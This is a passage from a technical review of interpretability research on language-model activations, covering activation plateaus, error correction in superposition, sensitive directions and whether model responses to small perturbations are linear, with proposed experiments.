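*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the directions are random and k features are active in d dimensions, the interference is about √(k/d). With 20 active features, this is 0.16 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small and 0.07 for 4,096 dimensions. An error of 0.16 hardly matters when a network reads a single feature, whose true value is 0 or 1, but it matters more when the next layers compute with the result.

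For example, a single unit such as ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) can detect whether two features are both present, but using one for every pair would require a very large layer. In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each neuron detects whether at least two features from a random subset are present. Averaging the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both features of a pair gives the answer for that pair. This takes far fewer neurons than there are pairs, but it adds interference to the answers, and that interference can grow exponentially over many layers. If each layer doubled an initial error of 0.01, the error would reach 0.64 after six layers, which is too large to distinguish 0 from 1.

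Hänni and colleagues therefore insert layers that correct errors. A simple function with this effect is

g(z) = ReLU(2z − ½) − ReLU(2z − 3/2)

The function g maps every reading below ¼ to 0 and every reading above ¾ to 1, with a slope of 2 in between. Raising a reading from 0 to 0.2 therefore has no effect, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the output by 0.4. A layer with fewer neurons than features can't apply g to each feature separately. Hänni and colleagues prove that such a layer can still reduce the interference by a fixed factor, provided the interference starts small and the number of features is at most about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. A deep network can run a long logical calculation in superposition by alternating these layers with layers that compute.

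A layer of threshold units can also compute ANDs of features and remove interference in one step. Li and colleagues calculate how many dimensions such a layer needs to get every pairwise AND right. For 100,000 features with 20 active, their formulas give between about 2,900 and 4,600 dimensions, depending on where the thresholds lie and how one counts errors. These figures are rough because the formulas hold in the limit of many active features. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, which is within this range.

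The theory predicts that a trained network should barely respond to small changes, and respond more strongly to changes along feature directions than to changes along others. It assumes that features are either on or off and that few are on at once, which may not be true of real networks. Hänni and colleagues say their picture "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

### A flat region around real activations

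Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested the first prediction on GPT-2 Small in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They rotated the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token of a ten-token text, towards random directions without changing its length. The KL divergence between the original and perturbed predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves the activation by 68% of its length.

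The flat start is weak evidence by itself, because KL curves always start flat. The comparison with random activations is better evidence. Heimersheim and Mendel drew vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, rotated them in the same way, and found no such flat stretch. The distance between the original and perturbed activations at a late layer, and their cosine similarity, also differed between real and random activations.

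The flat stretch around a real activation is its activation plateau, and the steep zone beyond it is the plateau boundary. However, the random vectors don't correspond to any text, and Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledge that the contrast may show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations unlike those it normally produces.

### Training makes the boundaries sharper

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved between two real activations instead of using random vectors. They took two prompts that differ only in the last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in". They replaced A, the first prompt's activation after the first layer, with A + α(B − A), where B is the second prompt's activation at the same point. Using 50 values of α from 0 to 1, they measured how far the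 final-layer activation moved.

For this pair, the output of Qwen2-0.5B stayed close to its value for the first prompt, then jumped and stayed close to its value for the second. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues infer that similar prompts share a stable region, their term for a plateau, while dissimilar prompts occupy different ones. But they plot each change as a fraction of the total change in output between the two prompts, so the plot doesn't show whether that total is small, as it should be within a shared region.

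They then repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books. In untrained OLMo models, the median curve was close to a straight line. It became steeper in the middle during training, and this change levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. Larger models also had steeper curves in both the OLMo and Qwen2 families. This is good evidence that plateaus come from training rather than from the transformer architecture. A steeper median curve could mean that more pairs have a boundary between them or that each boundary is narrower. Maps of two-dimensional slices through OLMo-7B's activation space show boundaries getting narrower, with some hint that regions also split.

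Stable regions are much larger than the linear regions of a ReLU network. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of MLP gates changed sign along a path between two dissimilar prompts, although the path crossed only one boundary between stable regions. Most of these sign changes must therefore have had little effect on the output, or their effects must have cancelled.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. Two years later, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* reported plateaus in Gemma-2-9B. The two experiments perturbed activations differently, which may explain the disagreement.

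### How plateaus build up over layers

Experiments on GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, also follow a path between two prompts that differ in the last token, but record the activation after every layer. Each layer flattens the two ends of the path slightly and steepens the middle. The effect depends mainly on how many layers lie between the perturbation and the measurement, though early layers contribute more than late ones.

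Gains multiply from layer to layer, so a small effect in each layer is enough to produce a sharp boundary. If each layer multiplied small displacements by 0.9 near the two ends of the path (the plateaus) and by 1.1 at its midpoint (the boundary), the gain at the boundary after 30 layers would be more than 400 times the gain on the plateaus.

To find out which sublayers cause the plateaus, the experimenters fixed the output of every attention sublayer at its average along the path. This barely changed the curves, but fixing the MLP outputs in the same way removed the plateaus completely. Attention does not seem to be the main cause in this model, although saturated attention heads could in principle produce a plateau.

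LayerNorm isn't necessary for the plateaus either. A version of GPT-2 Large that other researchers had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm had almost identical plateaus, although its MLPs could have taken over LayerNorm's role during fine-tuning. The Frobenius norm of the MLPs' Jacobians (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) was largest at the boundary, and more MLP units crossed zero there per unit of distance. The Frobenius norm combines all directions, so its peak doesn't show that the gain along the path was highest at the boundary. Measuring the gain along each step of the path would test this directly.

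These results explain how plateaus form in this model, but the detailed curves come from example pairs of prompts. Other pairs had no plateau, and no one can yet predict from the MLP weights which pairs will have one.

### Basins in larger models

The most detailed study so far is from October 2026. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, examined Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They rotate an activation x through a full circle,

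γ(θ) = ‖x‖(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1 and u is a direction of length 1 at right angles to it. Every point on the circle has the same length. Finlayson and colleagues pass these points through one or more layers, f, and measure two quantities. The norm growth ‖f(γ)‖/‖γ‖ is the factor by which the layers lengthen the activation. The speed is the length of the derivative of f(γ(θ)) with respect to θ, so it measures how strongly the output responds to a small further rotation.

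They compare natural activations with three kinds of synthetic ones. Norm-matched activations point in random directions and have lengths typical of natural ones. They are easy to recognise because they lie outside the region of moderate norm growth around natural activations. Gaussian activations have the mean and covariance of natural ones, as in Heimersheim and Mendel's test. Shuffled activations take each component from a different natural activation. At most layers, natural activations grew moderately, while Gaussian and shuffled ones often shrank. Shrinking is unusual because a layer can shorten the residual stream only by adding a vector that points partly against it, and a random vector in thousands of dimensions would hardly do so.

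A simple threshold on norm growth separated natural from Gaussian activations well. Finlayson and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation scores higher than a randomly chosen Gaussian one. Guessing would give 0.5. At each model's best layer, the AUROC was 0.983 in Llama, 0.997 in OLMo and 0.965 in Qwen. At a few layers, mostly near the end of the network, it was close to 0.5.

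As synthetic activations passed through more layers, their norm growth approached that of natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction spread across many layers. But every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so after enough layers the stream consists largely of these outputs. This alone could make a synthetic activation resemble a natural one, even if no layer removed any errors.

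The speed measurements relate more directly to plateaus. On a circle through two natural activations, the speed after several layers was low near each activation and high in between. Finlayson and colleagues call the low-speed regions basins and the peak between them a velocity barrier. Pairs of Gaussian or shuffled activations had no barrier. In a test on 128 new pairs per group, barrier height separated natural from synthetic pairs with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996.

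They describe the basins as attracting, which would require nearby activations to move closer together. A lower speed inside a basin than around it doesn't imply this. If the layers multiplied displacements by 1.2 inside a basin and by 5 at the barrier, the same pattern would appear, but activations inside the basin would still move apart.

### Moving activations from one basin to another

Finlayson and colleagues also tested whether basins help predict what a model writes. They subtracted the average activation for English Wikipedia text from the average for Chinese text at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the resulting vector to an activation from an English text often makes the model continue in Chinese. Maps of the surrounding space showed separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek, and the English basin was the largest.

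If steering works by moving an activation into another basin, the best strength should be the one that takes it to the point of lowest speed there. Finlayson and colleagues chose this strength separately for each activation and compared the results with those for fixed strengths. They tuned one of the fixed strengths on 1,000 activations from Wikipedia and tested all methods on 10,000 tokens from other websites:

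| Steering strength | Next token not Chinese | Next token Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 18.7% | 58.6% |
| Fixed, tuned | 8.2% | 74.8% |
| Chosen from the basins | 6.6% | 77.9% |
| Best possible for each activation | 3.9% | 82.4% |

The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language. On held-out Wikipedia text, the advantage over the tuned strength was smaller, about one percentage point for Chinese tokens.

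This is evidence that a basin's location contains useful information about the model's behaviour. But the method also adapts to each activation, while the other methods use one strength for all. A fairer comparison would include a simpler adaptive rule, such as moving every activation to the average Chinese value along the steering direction. If the basin method still did better, the gain would have to come from the basins themselves.

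In a smaller demonstration, they took Llama 3 8B Instruct at the start of its answer to "Why is the sky blue?" and moved a single activation into a basin associated with refusals. The model then refused to answer, and its activations for the following tokens also fell into that basin.

### Sensitive directions and the choice of baseline

If error correction protects features, the effect of a perturbation should depend on its direction as well as its size. Suppose a network suppresses any change smaller than T along a feature direction. A perturbation along a single feature then passes the threshold when its size reaches T. A perturbation spread evenly over n orthogonal features changes each one by only 1/√n of its total size, so it must reach T√n to pass. Directions in which relatively small perturbations escape suppression are therefore candidates for features, and researchers can look for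 them without knowing in advance what the features represent.

This would provide an independent check on sparse autoencoders, the most common method for finding features. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

where the directions dᵢ usually outnumber the dimensions of x, and only a few of the coefficients fᵢ(x) are nonzero for any one activation. Training adjusts the directions and the formula for the coefficients to make the approximation accurate while keeping the number of nonzero coefficients small. Researchers call the average number of nonzero coefficients L0. The components, called latents, often have a recognisable meaning, but this doesn't prove that the network uses them.

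Heimersheim and Mendel first used a cruder substitute for features, the direction from one real activation towards another. They reasoned that the difference between two real activations should consist of a few hundred features. When they moved activations along these directions, GPT-2 Small's output changed earlier than it did along directions towards random vectors with the same mean and covariance, which seemed to confirm the theory's second prediction.

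Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, then found a flaw in the comparison of real and random directions. A step from the base activation x towards a target t adds a multiple of t − x, which also weakens everything x already represents. They replaced this direction with the difference between two other activations, which doesn't contain x. Using about 2 million tokens and perturbing the residual stream before layer 6, they found that directions containing −x had a larger average effect than the new ones. With the new baseline, real and random activations gave nearly the same result, so most of the apparent advantage of real directions came from subtracting x. In a note added to the original report in September 2024, Heimersheim said he was less confident in the result about sensitive directions, but he didn't withdraw the result about plateaus.

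The correction may not apply to all of the original measurements. Lee and Heimersheim added vectors in a straight line, but some of Heimersheim and Mendel's perturbations were rotations. Rotating x towards t − x at constant length uses only the part of t − x perpendicular to x, so the −x drops out. Repeating the rotations with the new baseline would show whether any of the original effect remains.

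With the new baseline, sensitivity is also weaker evidence for features in sparse autoencoders than it first seemed. An earlier study had found that replacing an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction changed the predictions much more than a random perturbation of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed this for directions chosen uniformly at random, but found that differences between activations typically had effects similar to those of the reconstruction. Individual latents also had larger effects than uniformly random directions. Some types of autoencoder did better than the new baseline and others did worse, and those with a lower L0 had directions with stronger effects.

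### Do combinations of features have plateaus?

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from the latents of a sparse autoencoder. One method replaced each active latent with another that is active about equally often. A more careful method also reproduced the angles between the strongest latent and the others. Giglemiani and colleagues then moved 1,000 real activations towards each kind of target and recorded the perturbation length at which the response rose most steeply:

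| Target | Average length at steepest rise |
|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 |
| Latents with matched frequencies and angles | 21.7 |
| Latents with matched frequencies | 24.8 |
| Random vector with matched mean and covariance | 26.2 |

The carefully built targets behaved almost like real activations. But this test used directions that contain −x, so Lee and Heimersheim's criticism applies to it too.

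In a second test, Giglemiani and colleagues moved the artificial activations towards random vectors. Both kinds of artificial activation had weaker plateaus than real activations. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory, which predicts that a network suppresses small perturbations to almost any combination of a few features. The latents may not be the network's true features, or plateaus may depend on which features normally occur together. The second explanation would suggest that networks suppress perturbations to typical activations rather than to features in general.

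### The shape of a plateau's boundary

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim compare perturbations along two directions with mixtures of the two, so they don't have to choose an outside baseline. If a network has a separate threshold for each of two features, an even mixture has to be larger than a perturbation along either feature's direction alone to cross a threshold.

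They rotate the residual stream at layer 2 and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the median response over 30 short texts exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum response along the less responsive direction, so that the response reaches it along both.

Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for the two pure directions, and α the angle for a mixture with weights cos φ and sin φ. They fit the exponent p in

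(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

This curve is a superellipse. It is an ellipse for p = 2 and approaches a rectangle as p grows. The rectangle corresponds to two independent thresholds. In the scaled coordinates, an even mixture has to be 2^(½ − 1/p) times as far from the origin as a pure direction to reach the curve. This factor is 1 for p = 2, 1.12 for p = 3 and 1.41 in the limit of a rectangle.

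The fit uses only the contour at which the response reaches a fixed value. Measuring the square of the response instead, with the threshold squared as well, would leave p unchanged. The method therefore avoids the problem that some metrics grow in proportion to ε and others to ε². (At thresholds low enough for the leading quadratic term to dominate, p would have to be 2 for any direction.)

The best candidates for features are contrastive directions. Da Silva and Heimersheim obtained one for gender by subtracting the average activation for sentences such as "She ran home" from the average for matching sentences such as "He ran home". They built 33 directions for concepts, natural languages and programming languages, and used the 318 pairs of directions that overlapped little. The value of p for wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B was 2.40. They also tested frequently active latents of a sparse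 autoencoder and directions from MELBO, a method that searches for perturbations with the largest effect on later layers.

Their controls were uniformly random directions, the principal components of activations, and averages of differences between randomly paired activations. The last control is the strictest, because it follows the recipe for contrastive directions but leaves out the shared concept. The last column of this table gives the extra strength that an even mixture needs at the median exponent:

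| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Autoencoder latents | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

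The difference is clear for contrastive directions but weaker for MELBO, whose interval almost includes 2. All the effects are small. The contours typically deviate from the fitted superellipse by up to 2%, so a 5% bulge is convincing mainly because it recurs across many pairs.

The pattern also recurs across models and methods. For contrastive directions, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 in Gemma-2-9B and five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. It also stayed in that range at different layers and token positions, with other metrics and thresholds, and when da Silva and Heimersheim added vectors instead of rotating. When they gradually turned the contrastive directions towards random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

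### A test with known features

The true features of real models aren't known, so da Silva and Heimersheim also applied the method to an artificial network that removes noise from its input. It has 1,024 hidden neurons and between 4,096 and 16,384 features, two of which are present at a time. For pairs of true features, p was between 3 and 3.4. In one example, the response crossed the threshold at perturbation sizes of about 4.1 to 4.3 along two features, 4.7 along their even mixture and 5.9 along a random direction.

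Turning the directions away from the true features lowered p towards 2. When their cosine similarity with the features was about 0.8, p was between 2.3 and 2.6, similar to the values for language models. The contrastive directions could therefore be imperfect versions of features with a higher p.

The artificial network confirms that the method can detect error correction, but it doesn't show that training produces any. Its connections are random, and da Silva and Heimersheim mainly tuned the connection density and the scale of the inputs and outputs. Its activation function, tanh³, is flat around zero, so the network suppresses small inputs by design.

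In preliminary experiments, da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponent p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They conclude that an exponent above 2 is probably necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

### Do plateaus require superposition?

In a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's report, a reader named Lawrence argues that their results would follow from two facts, neither of which depends on the model having more features than dimensions. First, a good model gives similar answers to similar inputs, so its output should change little around a real activation. This reasoning doesn't apply to activations that never occur in practice. Second, the model reads information along particular directions. A perturbation along one of these directions has a large effect, but a random perturbation in a high-dimensional space has little effect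 because it is nearly at right angles to each of them.

Heimersheim accepted that the results don't distinguish superposition from its absence, but replied that correct behaviour doesn't explain how the model achieves this robustness. If the plateau arose when the model converts its final activations into probabilities, perturbing a late layer should produce the same pattern. When he perturbed the 12th layer instead of the second, the difference between real and random directions disappeared. He concluded that some kind of error correction must happen between the layers, though it could be as simple as ReLU-like units whose inputs have to pass a threshold.

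The later results fit Lawrence's explanation too. Untrained models have no correct behaviour to protect, which would explain why they lack plateaus. Unfamiliar combinations of latents would have weaker plateaus because training never required the model to handle them consistently. Da Silva and Heimersheim mention the related possibility that real activations lie on a curved, lower-dimensional surface and that later layers move perturbed activations back towards it. This would correct errors without fixed feature directions.

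The exponent is more specific, but it doesn't require superposition either. Da Silva and Heimersheim argue that a network in superposition needs p above 2, because a quadratic response cannot favour more directions than there are dimensions. For example, take three feature directions in a plane, 120° apart. The sum of a perturbation's squared projections onto them is 3/2 times its squared length, whichever way it points, so the sum favours none of the three. A higher exponent can remove this limit, though for these three directions it has to exceed 4. But p can also exceed 2 without superposition. Two features at right angles, each with its own threshold, also produce a contour that bulges outwards, and they fit into two dimensions.

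To support superposition specifically, researchers would have to find more privileged directions than the residual stream has dimensions. Da Silva and Heimersheim tested 33 contrastive directions and 33 autoencoder latents, while the stream in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions. Their results are therefore evidence for thresholds along particular directions, but the network could have these without representing more features than the stream has dimensions.

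## Whether plateaus contradict a linear response

Luick finds that the response is proportional to the perturbation up to about a tenth of an activation's length, while Heimersheim and Mendel find that GPT-2 Small's output barely changes until an activation has turned by 40°. These results would contradict each other only if they concerned the same kind of response to perturbations of the same size, and they mostly don't.

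### Rotations and rescalings on one scale

Rotating a vector by an angle θ without changing its length moves its tip by 2 sin(θ/2) times that length, so a 40° rotation moves the tip by 0.68 of the length. Rescaling a vector by 10% moves its tip by 0.10 of its length, as far as a 5.7° rotation does. Luick's exponents hold for displacements up to about 0.10, and the plateau ends almost seven times farther out.

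The effective gap is probably even wider, because normalisation reduces Luick's 10% rescaling to a rotation of at most about 3° at the first MLP, and perhaps less than 1°.

The experiments also differ in most other respects:

| | Luick | Heimersheim and Mendel | Janiak and colleagues | *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer perturbed | Input to the first layer | After the first layer | After the first layer | Layer 2 |
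| Direction | The token's own vector | Random, or towards another activation | Towards another activation | Candidate features and their mixtures |
| Position read | The perturbed token and all later ones | The perturbed token | The perturbed token | The perturbed token |
| Main metric | Length of the difference, cosine similarity | KL divergence | Distance at the final layer | Length of the difference at the second-to-last layer |
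| Averaging | Mean over positions and 32 sequences | None (separate curves) | Median over 1,000 pairs | Median over 30 texts |

The position where the response is measured matters because the residual connection carries a perturbation up through the layers at the perturbed token unless a sublayer cancels it. Part of the response at that token is therefore proportional to ε by construction. At later tokens, the whole response arrives through attention, so Luick's proportional response 63 positions later is better evidence that the sublayers themselves respond to small changes.

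### How a linear network can look flat

Suppose a network's logits change in exact proportion to the displacement, and the KL divergence reaches 0.5 at a rotation of 40°. (Heimersheim and Mendel use 0.5 as their criterion when they compare the plateau's size in different directions.) Since KL grows as ε², the rest of the curve follows:

| Rotation | Displacement | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7° | 0.10 | 0.011 |
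| 10° | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 20° | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 40° | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 180° | 2.00 | 4.3 |

Heimersheim and Mendel scan rotations up to 180°. If the quadratic formula held that far, the curve at 20° would reach only 3% of its height at 180° and would look like a plateau. In a plot of the square root of KL, the same point would be at 17%.

Measuring lengths instead of KL doesn't remove the problem if the experimenter records only the point at which the response crosses a threshold. Giglemiani and colleagues moved real, synthetic and random activations of GPT-2 towards random ones and noted the step at which the distance at layer 11 passed 20. A response that rises by 1 per unit of perturbation reaches 20 after 20 units, and so does one that stays at zero for 18 units and then rises by 10 per unit. A late crossing therefore shows that the average gain up to that point was low, but not that the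 curve was ever flat. The weaker plateaus that Giglemiani and colleagues found around synthetic activations could reflect a higher gain from the start.

### What a linear network cannot reproduce

If a network were a linear function plus a constant, its Jacobian would be the same at every activation, so adding a given vector would change a late layer equally from any starting point. But Heimersheim and Mendel find that in GPT-2 Small, the distances at a late layer differ between real and random starting points. The KL curves alone would be weaker evidence, because the softmax is more sensitive for some predictions than for others. With two tokens, the same small change in the logits produces about 25 times as much divergence when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 as when they are 0.99 and 0.01.

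A linear network's output would also change at a constant rate along a straight path between two activations. Janiak and colleagues found S-shaped curves in trained models and nearly straight ones in untrained models. They measured distances, so the quadratic growth of KL divergence with ε can't explain the S-shape. In the GPT-2 Large experiments, the late activation moved farthest per step at the plateau boundary, where the norms of the MLP Jacobians also peaked. Both quantities would be constant in a linear network, apart from small effects from following an arc instead of a straight line. Plateaus therefore show that the network is nonlinear over distances comparable to the gap between two real activations.

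### Two readings of a plateau

On one reading, both sets of results are correct. The gain is low near a natural activation, so a small perturbation produces a small but proportional response, and the response rises steeply only once the perturbation is larger. Luick measured responses to small perturbations, while the plateau experiments mostly measured responses to larger ones.

The stronger reading is that a trained network removes perturbations below a threshold, so no proportional response exists there. This would contradict Luick. It can't be literally true of GPT-2, Llama or Gemma, because their components (GELU or Swish, softmax, and normalisation with its small constant) are analytic, meaning that they equal their Taylor series near every point. If an analytic function of one variable is zero throughout an interval, however short, it is zero everywhere. The response along a line therefore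 can't be exactly zero up to some ε and then rise, although it can in a ReLU network. For these models, the stronger reading can only mean that the gain is so low, and the linear range so narrow, that the proportional part doesn't matter.

Most of the evidence is against even this weaker version. Luick's averaged results don't rule it out on their own, because an average over many sequences can look proportional even if each sequence responds in a sudden jump, as long as the jumps occur at evenly spread perturbation sizes. But many of the jumps would then have to occur below 0.01, which is incompatible with plateaus that extend to 0.68.

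*Chaos in reason* provides more direct evidence, because normalisation doesn't cancel its random perturbations. They grow rapidly over the first few layers, so most of the perturbation that reaches the middle layers, where the exponent is 0.993, comes from the sublayers and not from the residual connection alone. The paper also measures the gain of each MLP at natural activations, averaged over all directions as a mean square, and finds it above 1 in all but the first few layers. These gains are relative to the normalised input, so in units of the residual stream they could be well below 1 where the stream's norm is large, but they are still far from zero. The attention heads aren't saturated either, since the entropy of their weights, which measures how widely the weights spread, is between 40% and 80% of its maximum.

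So the evidence favours a low gain over no gain. It doesn't settle how far into the plateau the response stays proportional, because curves that look alike on an ordinary plot can have very different linear ranges. Suppose the boundary is at a displacement of 0.7. In one network, the gain is constant up to 0.5 and then rises steeply, which gives a linear range of at least 0.5. In another, the response follows the logistic curve

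1 / (1 + e^(−(ε − 0.7)/0.1))

measured from its value at ε = 0. This curve also looks flat and then steep, but its linear range is only 0.02, and at ε = 0.1 the response is already 72% above the linear prediction.

Luick's exponents do not rule out the logistic curve, so a plateau with a narrow proportional zone at its centre is still possible. A rescaling of 0.1 may amount to a rotation of only 0.01 to 0.05 radians, at which the logistic curve departs from linearity by 5% to 30%. A 30% departure would be visible in Luick's data, but a 5% departure might not be.

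### The superellipse exponent at low thresholds

The exponent p that da Silva and Heimersheim fit to plateau boundaries provides a separate test. Its median is 2.30 for contrastive directions. When p is above 2, an even mixture of two directions must be larger than a perturbation along either one alone to cross the threshold.

Consider a perturbation with small components a and b along two perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂. To leading order, the squared length of the response is a quadratic form:

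‖aJd₁ + bJd₂‖² = a²‖Jd₁‖² + b²‖Jd₂‖² + 2ab(Jd₁ · Jd₂)

If the responses Jd₁ and Jd₂ are at right angles, the cross term disappears, the contour is an ellipse, and p is 2. If the network has a low but nonzero gain inside the plateau, p must therefore fall towards 2 as the threshold decreases. If Jd₁ and Jd₂ were both zero, second derivatives would dominate, the squared response would be of fourth degree, and two independent features would give p = 4. Without a cross term, the 2.30 that da Silva and Heimersheim measured can't be the limit for small perturbations in a smooth network, so it must come from a mixture of terms at the perturbation size they used.

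The measurements were not close to that limit. The lowest threshold was a quarter of the maximum response, down from half. On the steep part of a curve, halving the threshold changes the perturbation size needed to reach it very little. The medians across all variations, including changes of model and layer, were between 2.11 and 2.50.

An earlier version of their method, which used a single threshold for all directions, reached smaller angles. But sensitivities measured by KL differed by a factor of about 70, so the least responsive directions never reached the threshold and the most responsive ones crossed it at very small angles, which left most of the fits ill-defined. The exponent should approach 2 at those very small angles, so they would be worth revisiting with a lower threshold for each pair and a finer grid.

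#### Could cross terms or medians produce the same exponent?

Da Silva and Heimersheim make each pair of directions perpendicular at the layer they perturb, but the responses at the late layer needn't be perpendicular. Their model leaves the cross term out. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between Jd₁ and Jd₂, and scale the axes so that each pure direction reaches the threshold at 1. The contour of the quadratic form is then

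u² + v² + 2ρuv = 1

and the superellipse that passes through the same point at u = v has

p = 2 / (1 + log₂(1 + ρ))

A cosine of ρ = −0.086 is enough to give p = 2.30 in a perfectly linear network. Cosines of random sign would raise the mean exponent but wouldn't shift the median, because half the pairs would have exponents below 2. For example, ρ = 0.2 and ρ = −0.2 give exponents of 1.58 and 2.95, which average 2.27. To raise the median, the contrastive directions would need mostly negative cosines. That seems unlikely, since the sign of a direction such as "he" minus "she" is mostly a convention, but it is easy to check. Da Silva and Heimersheim mixed each pair only with positive weights. Reversing one direction changes the sign of ρ, so an exponent of 2.30 caused by the cross term would drop to about 1.8, while one caused by thresholds equally high on both sides would stay above 2.

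Taking medians over texts could cause trouble as well. Imagine three texts, each with an exactly quadratic response and no cross term:

| | Squared gain along d₁ | Squared gain along d₂ | Squared gain along an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Text 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Text 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |

The even mixture must be 35% larger than either pure direction to reach the same median response. This is close to the 41% that two independent thresholds would require, even though no text has a threshold. The effect occurs only if a different minority of texts barely responds to each direction. If the squared gains are skewed towards a few very responsive texts, the bias reverses and lowers p.

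Da Silva and Heimersheim report that response size varies a lot between texts, but mostly by a factor common to all directions, which would cancel. But their wealth and gender directions had a larger effect than the random baseline in at least 63% of texts at every angle, so up to 37% of texts may have shown no advantage at some angles. Random directions should have more uniform effects, so the controls don't rule out this bias, though fitting p separately for each text would.

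Their artificial network avoids the problem because they perturb it around one fixed input. Testing the small-perturbation limit there would also take little compute. The network's activation function is flat at zero, but in the version with eight features per neuron, each neuron connects to a given feature with probability 0.1, so just under a fifth of the neurons receive a nonzero input from the two active features. These neurons respond in proportion to small perturbations, while the others respond only to larger ones. As the threshold falls, the network's median exponent should drop from about 3 to about 2, even though da Silva and Heimersheim chose it as a model of error correction. A weak linear response and a threshold can evidently coexist in one network.

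### An experiment that would decide

The most informative measurement would be the local slope

s(ε) = d log R / d log ε

where R is the length of the response. A slope of 1 means proportionality, whatever the gain. For the logistic curve above, the slope is already 1.6 at ε = 0.1 and reaches 3.1 at 0.3, although the curve still looks flat on an ordinary plot.

GPT-2-XL would be a good model to use because Luick has already studied it, smaller GPT-2 models have plateaus, and its weights need only about 6 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. The experimenter would perturb the residual stream after the first layer, starting from natural activations and from synthetic ones with the same mean and covariance. The directions should include the activation's own vector (for comparison with Luick), random vectors, differences between two other natural activations, and contrastive directions. For every direction,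 the displacement as a fraction of the activation's length, ε, would run from 0.001 to 1 in about 30 logarithmic steps, with both signs.

At several depths, the experimenter would record the response at later tokens and at the perturbed one. At the perturbed token, subtracting the original perturbation from the difference between the two runs would leave only what the sublayers contributed. The slopes should be computed for each text before any averaging, and a few runs in 64-bit precision would show whether rounding affects the smallest strengths. The main possibilities predict different results:

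| | Slope well inside the plateau | Slope near the boundary | Gain at ε = 0.001, natural against synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low gain, then a steep rise | 1 over a wide range | Well above 1 | Lower |
| Suppression below a threshold | Above 1 from very small sizes | Well above 1 | Far lower |
| A linear network behind a misleading metric | 1 | 1 | Equal |

Luick's linear range would also hold inside plateaus if the slope stayed between 0.9 and 1.1 up to ε = 0.1 in every direction. If the slope instead exceeded 1.5 at ε = 0.02 along random or contrastive directions, the wide linear range would be specific to rescaling.

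As of October 2026, no published study appears to have done all of this, but several have done parts. *Chaos in reason* uses random directions and natural inputs and measures the response at every layer. But it doesn't include synthetic activations, and it fits one exponent to a whole range of sizes instead of reporting the slope at each. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez also vary the perturbation strength at natural activations, but they perturb layer 7, which leaves fewer layers in which a plateau could build up.

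Jing and colleagues hold the layer and direction fixed and change only the size of the noise, which is the right design. In the middle and late layers of LLaMA-2-7B, the gain is higher for noise of 0.01% than for noise of 1%, so the average slope between these sizes is below 1. If the gain fell by a factor of four over this hundredfold range, for example, the average slope would be 0.70. A plateau requires a gain that rises with size. Unless rounding explains this result, it counts against both a wide linear range and the suppression of small perturbations.

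Existing data might answer part of the question. The speed that Finlayson and colleagues measured along their circles is a gain. Replotting it against the angle from each natural activation, on log-log axes, would show the angle at which it stops being constant and begins to rise.

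## Whether a first-order estimate predicts a full-size intervention

To learn what a component does, researchers usually replace its activation with the value it takes on a different text, rather than changing it slightly. Testing every component this way is slow, so many estimate the effect from a derivative instead. The estimate is accurate only if the response stays proportional to the size of the change, up to the full replacement. Comparing the estimate with the measured effect therefore tests how far the linear response extends.

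### Swapping an activation

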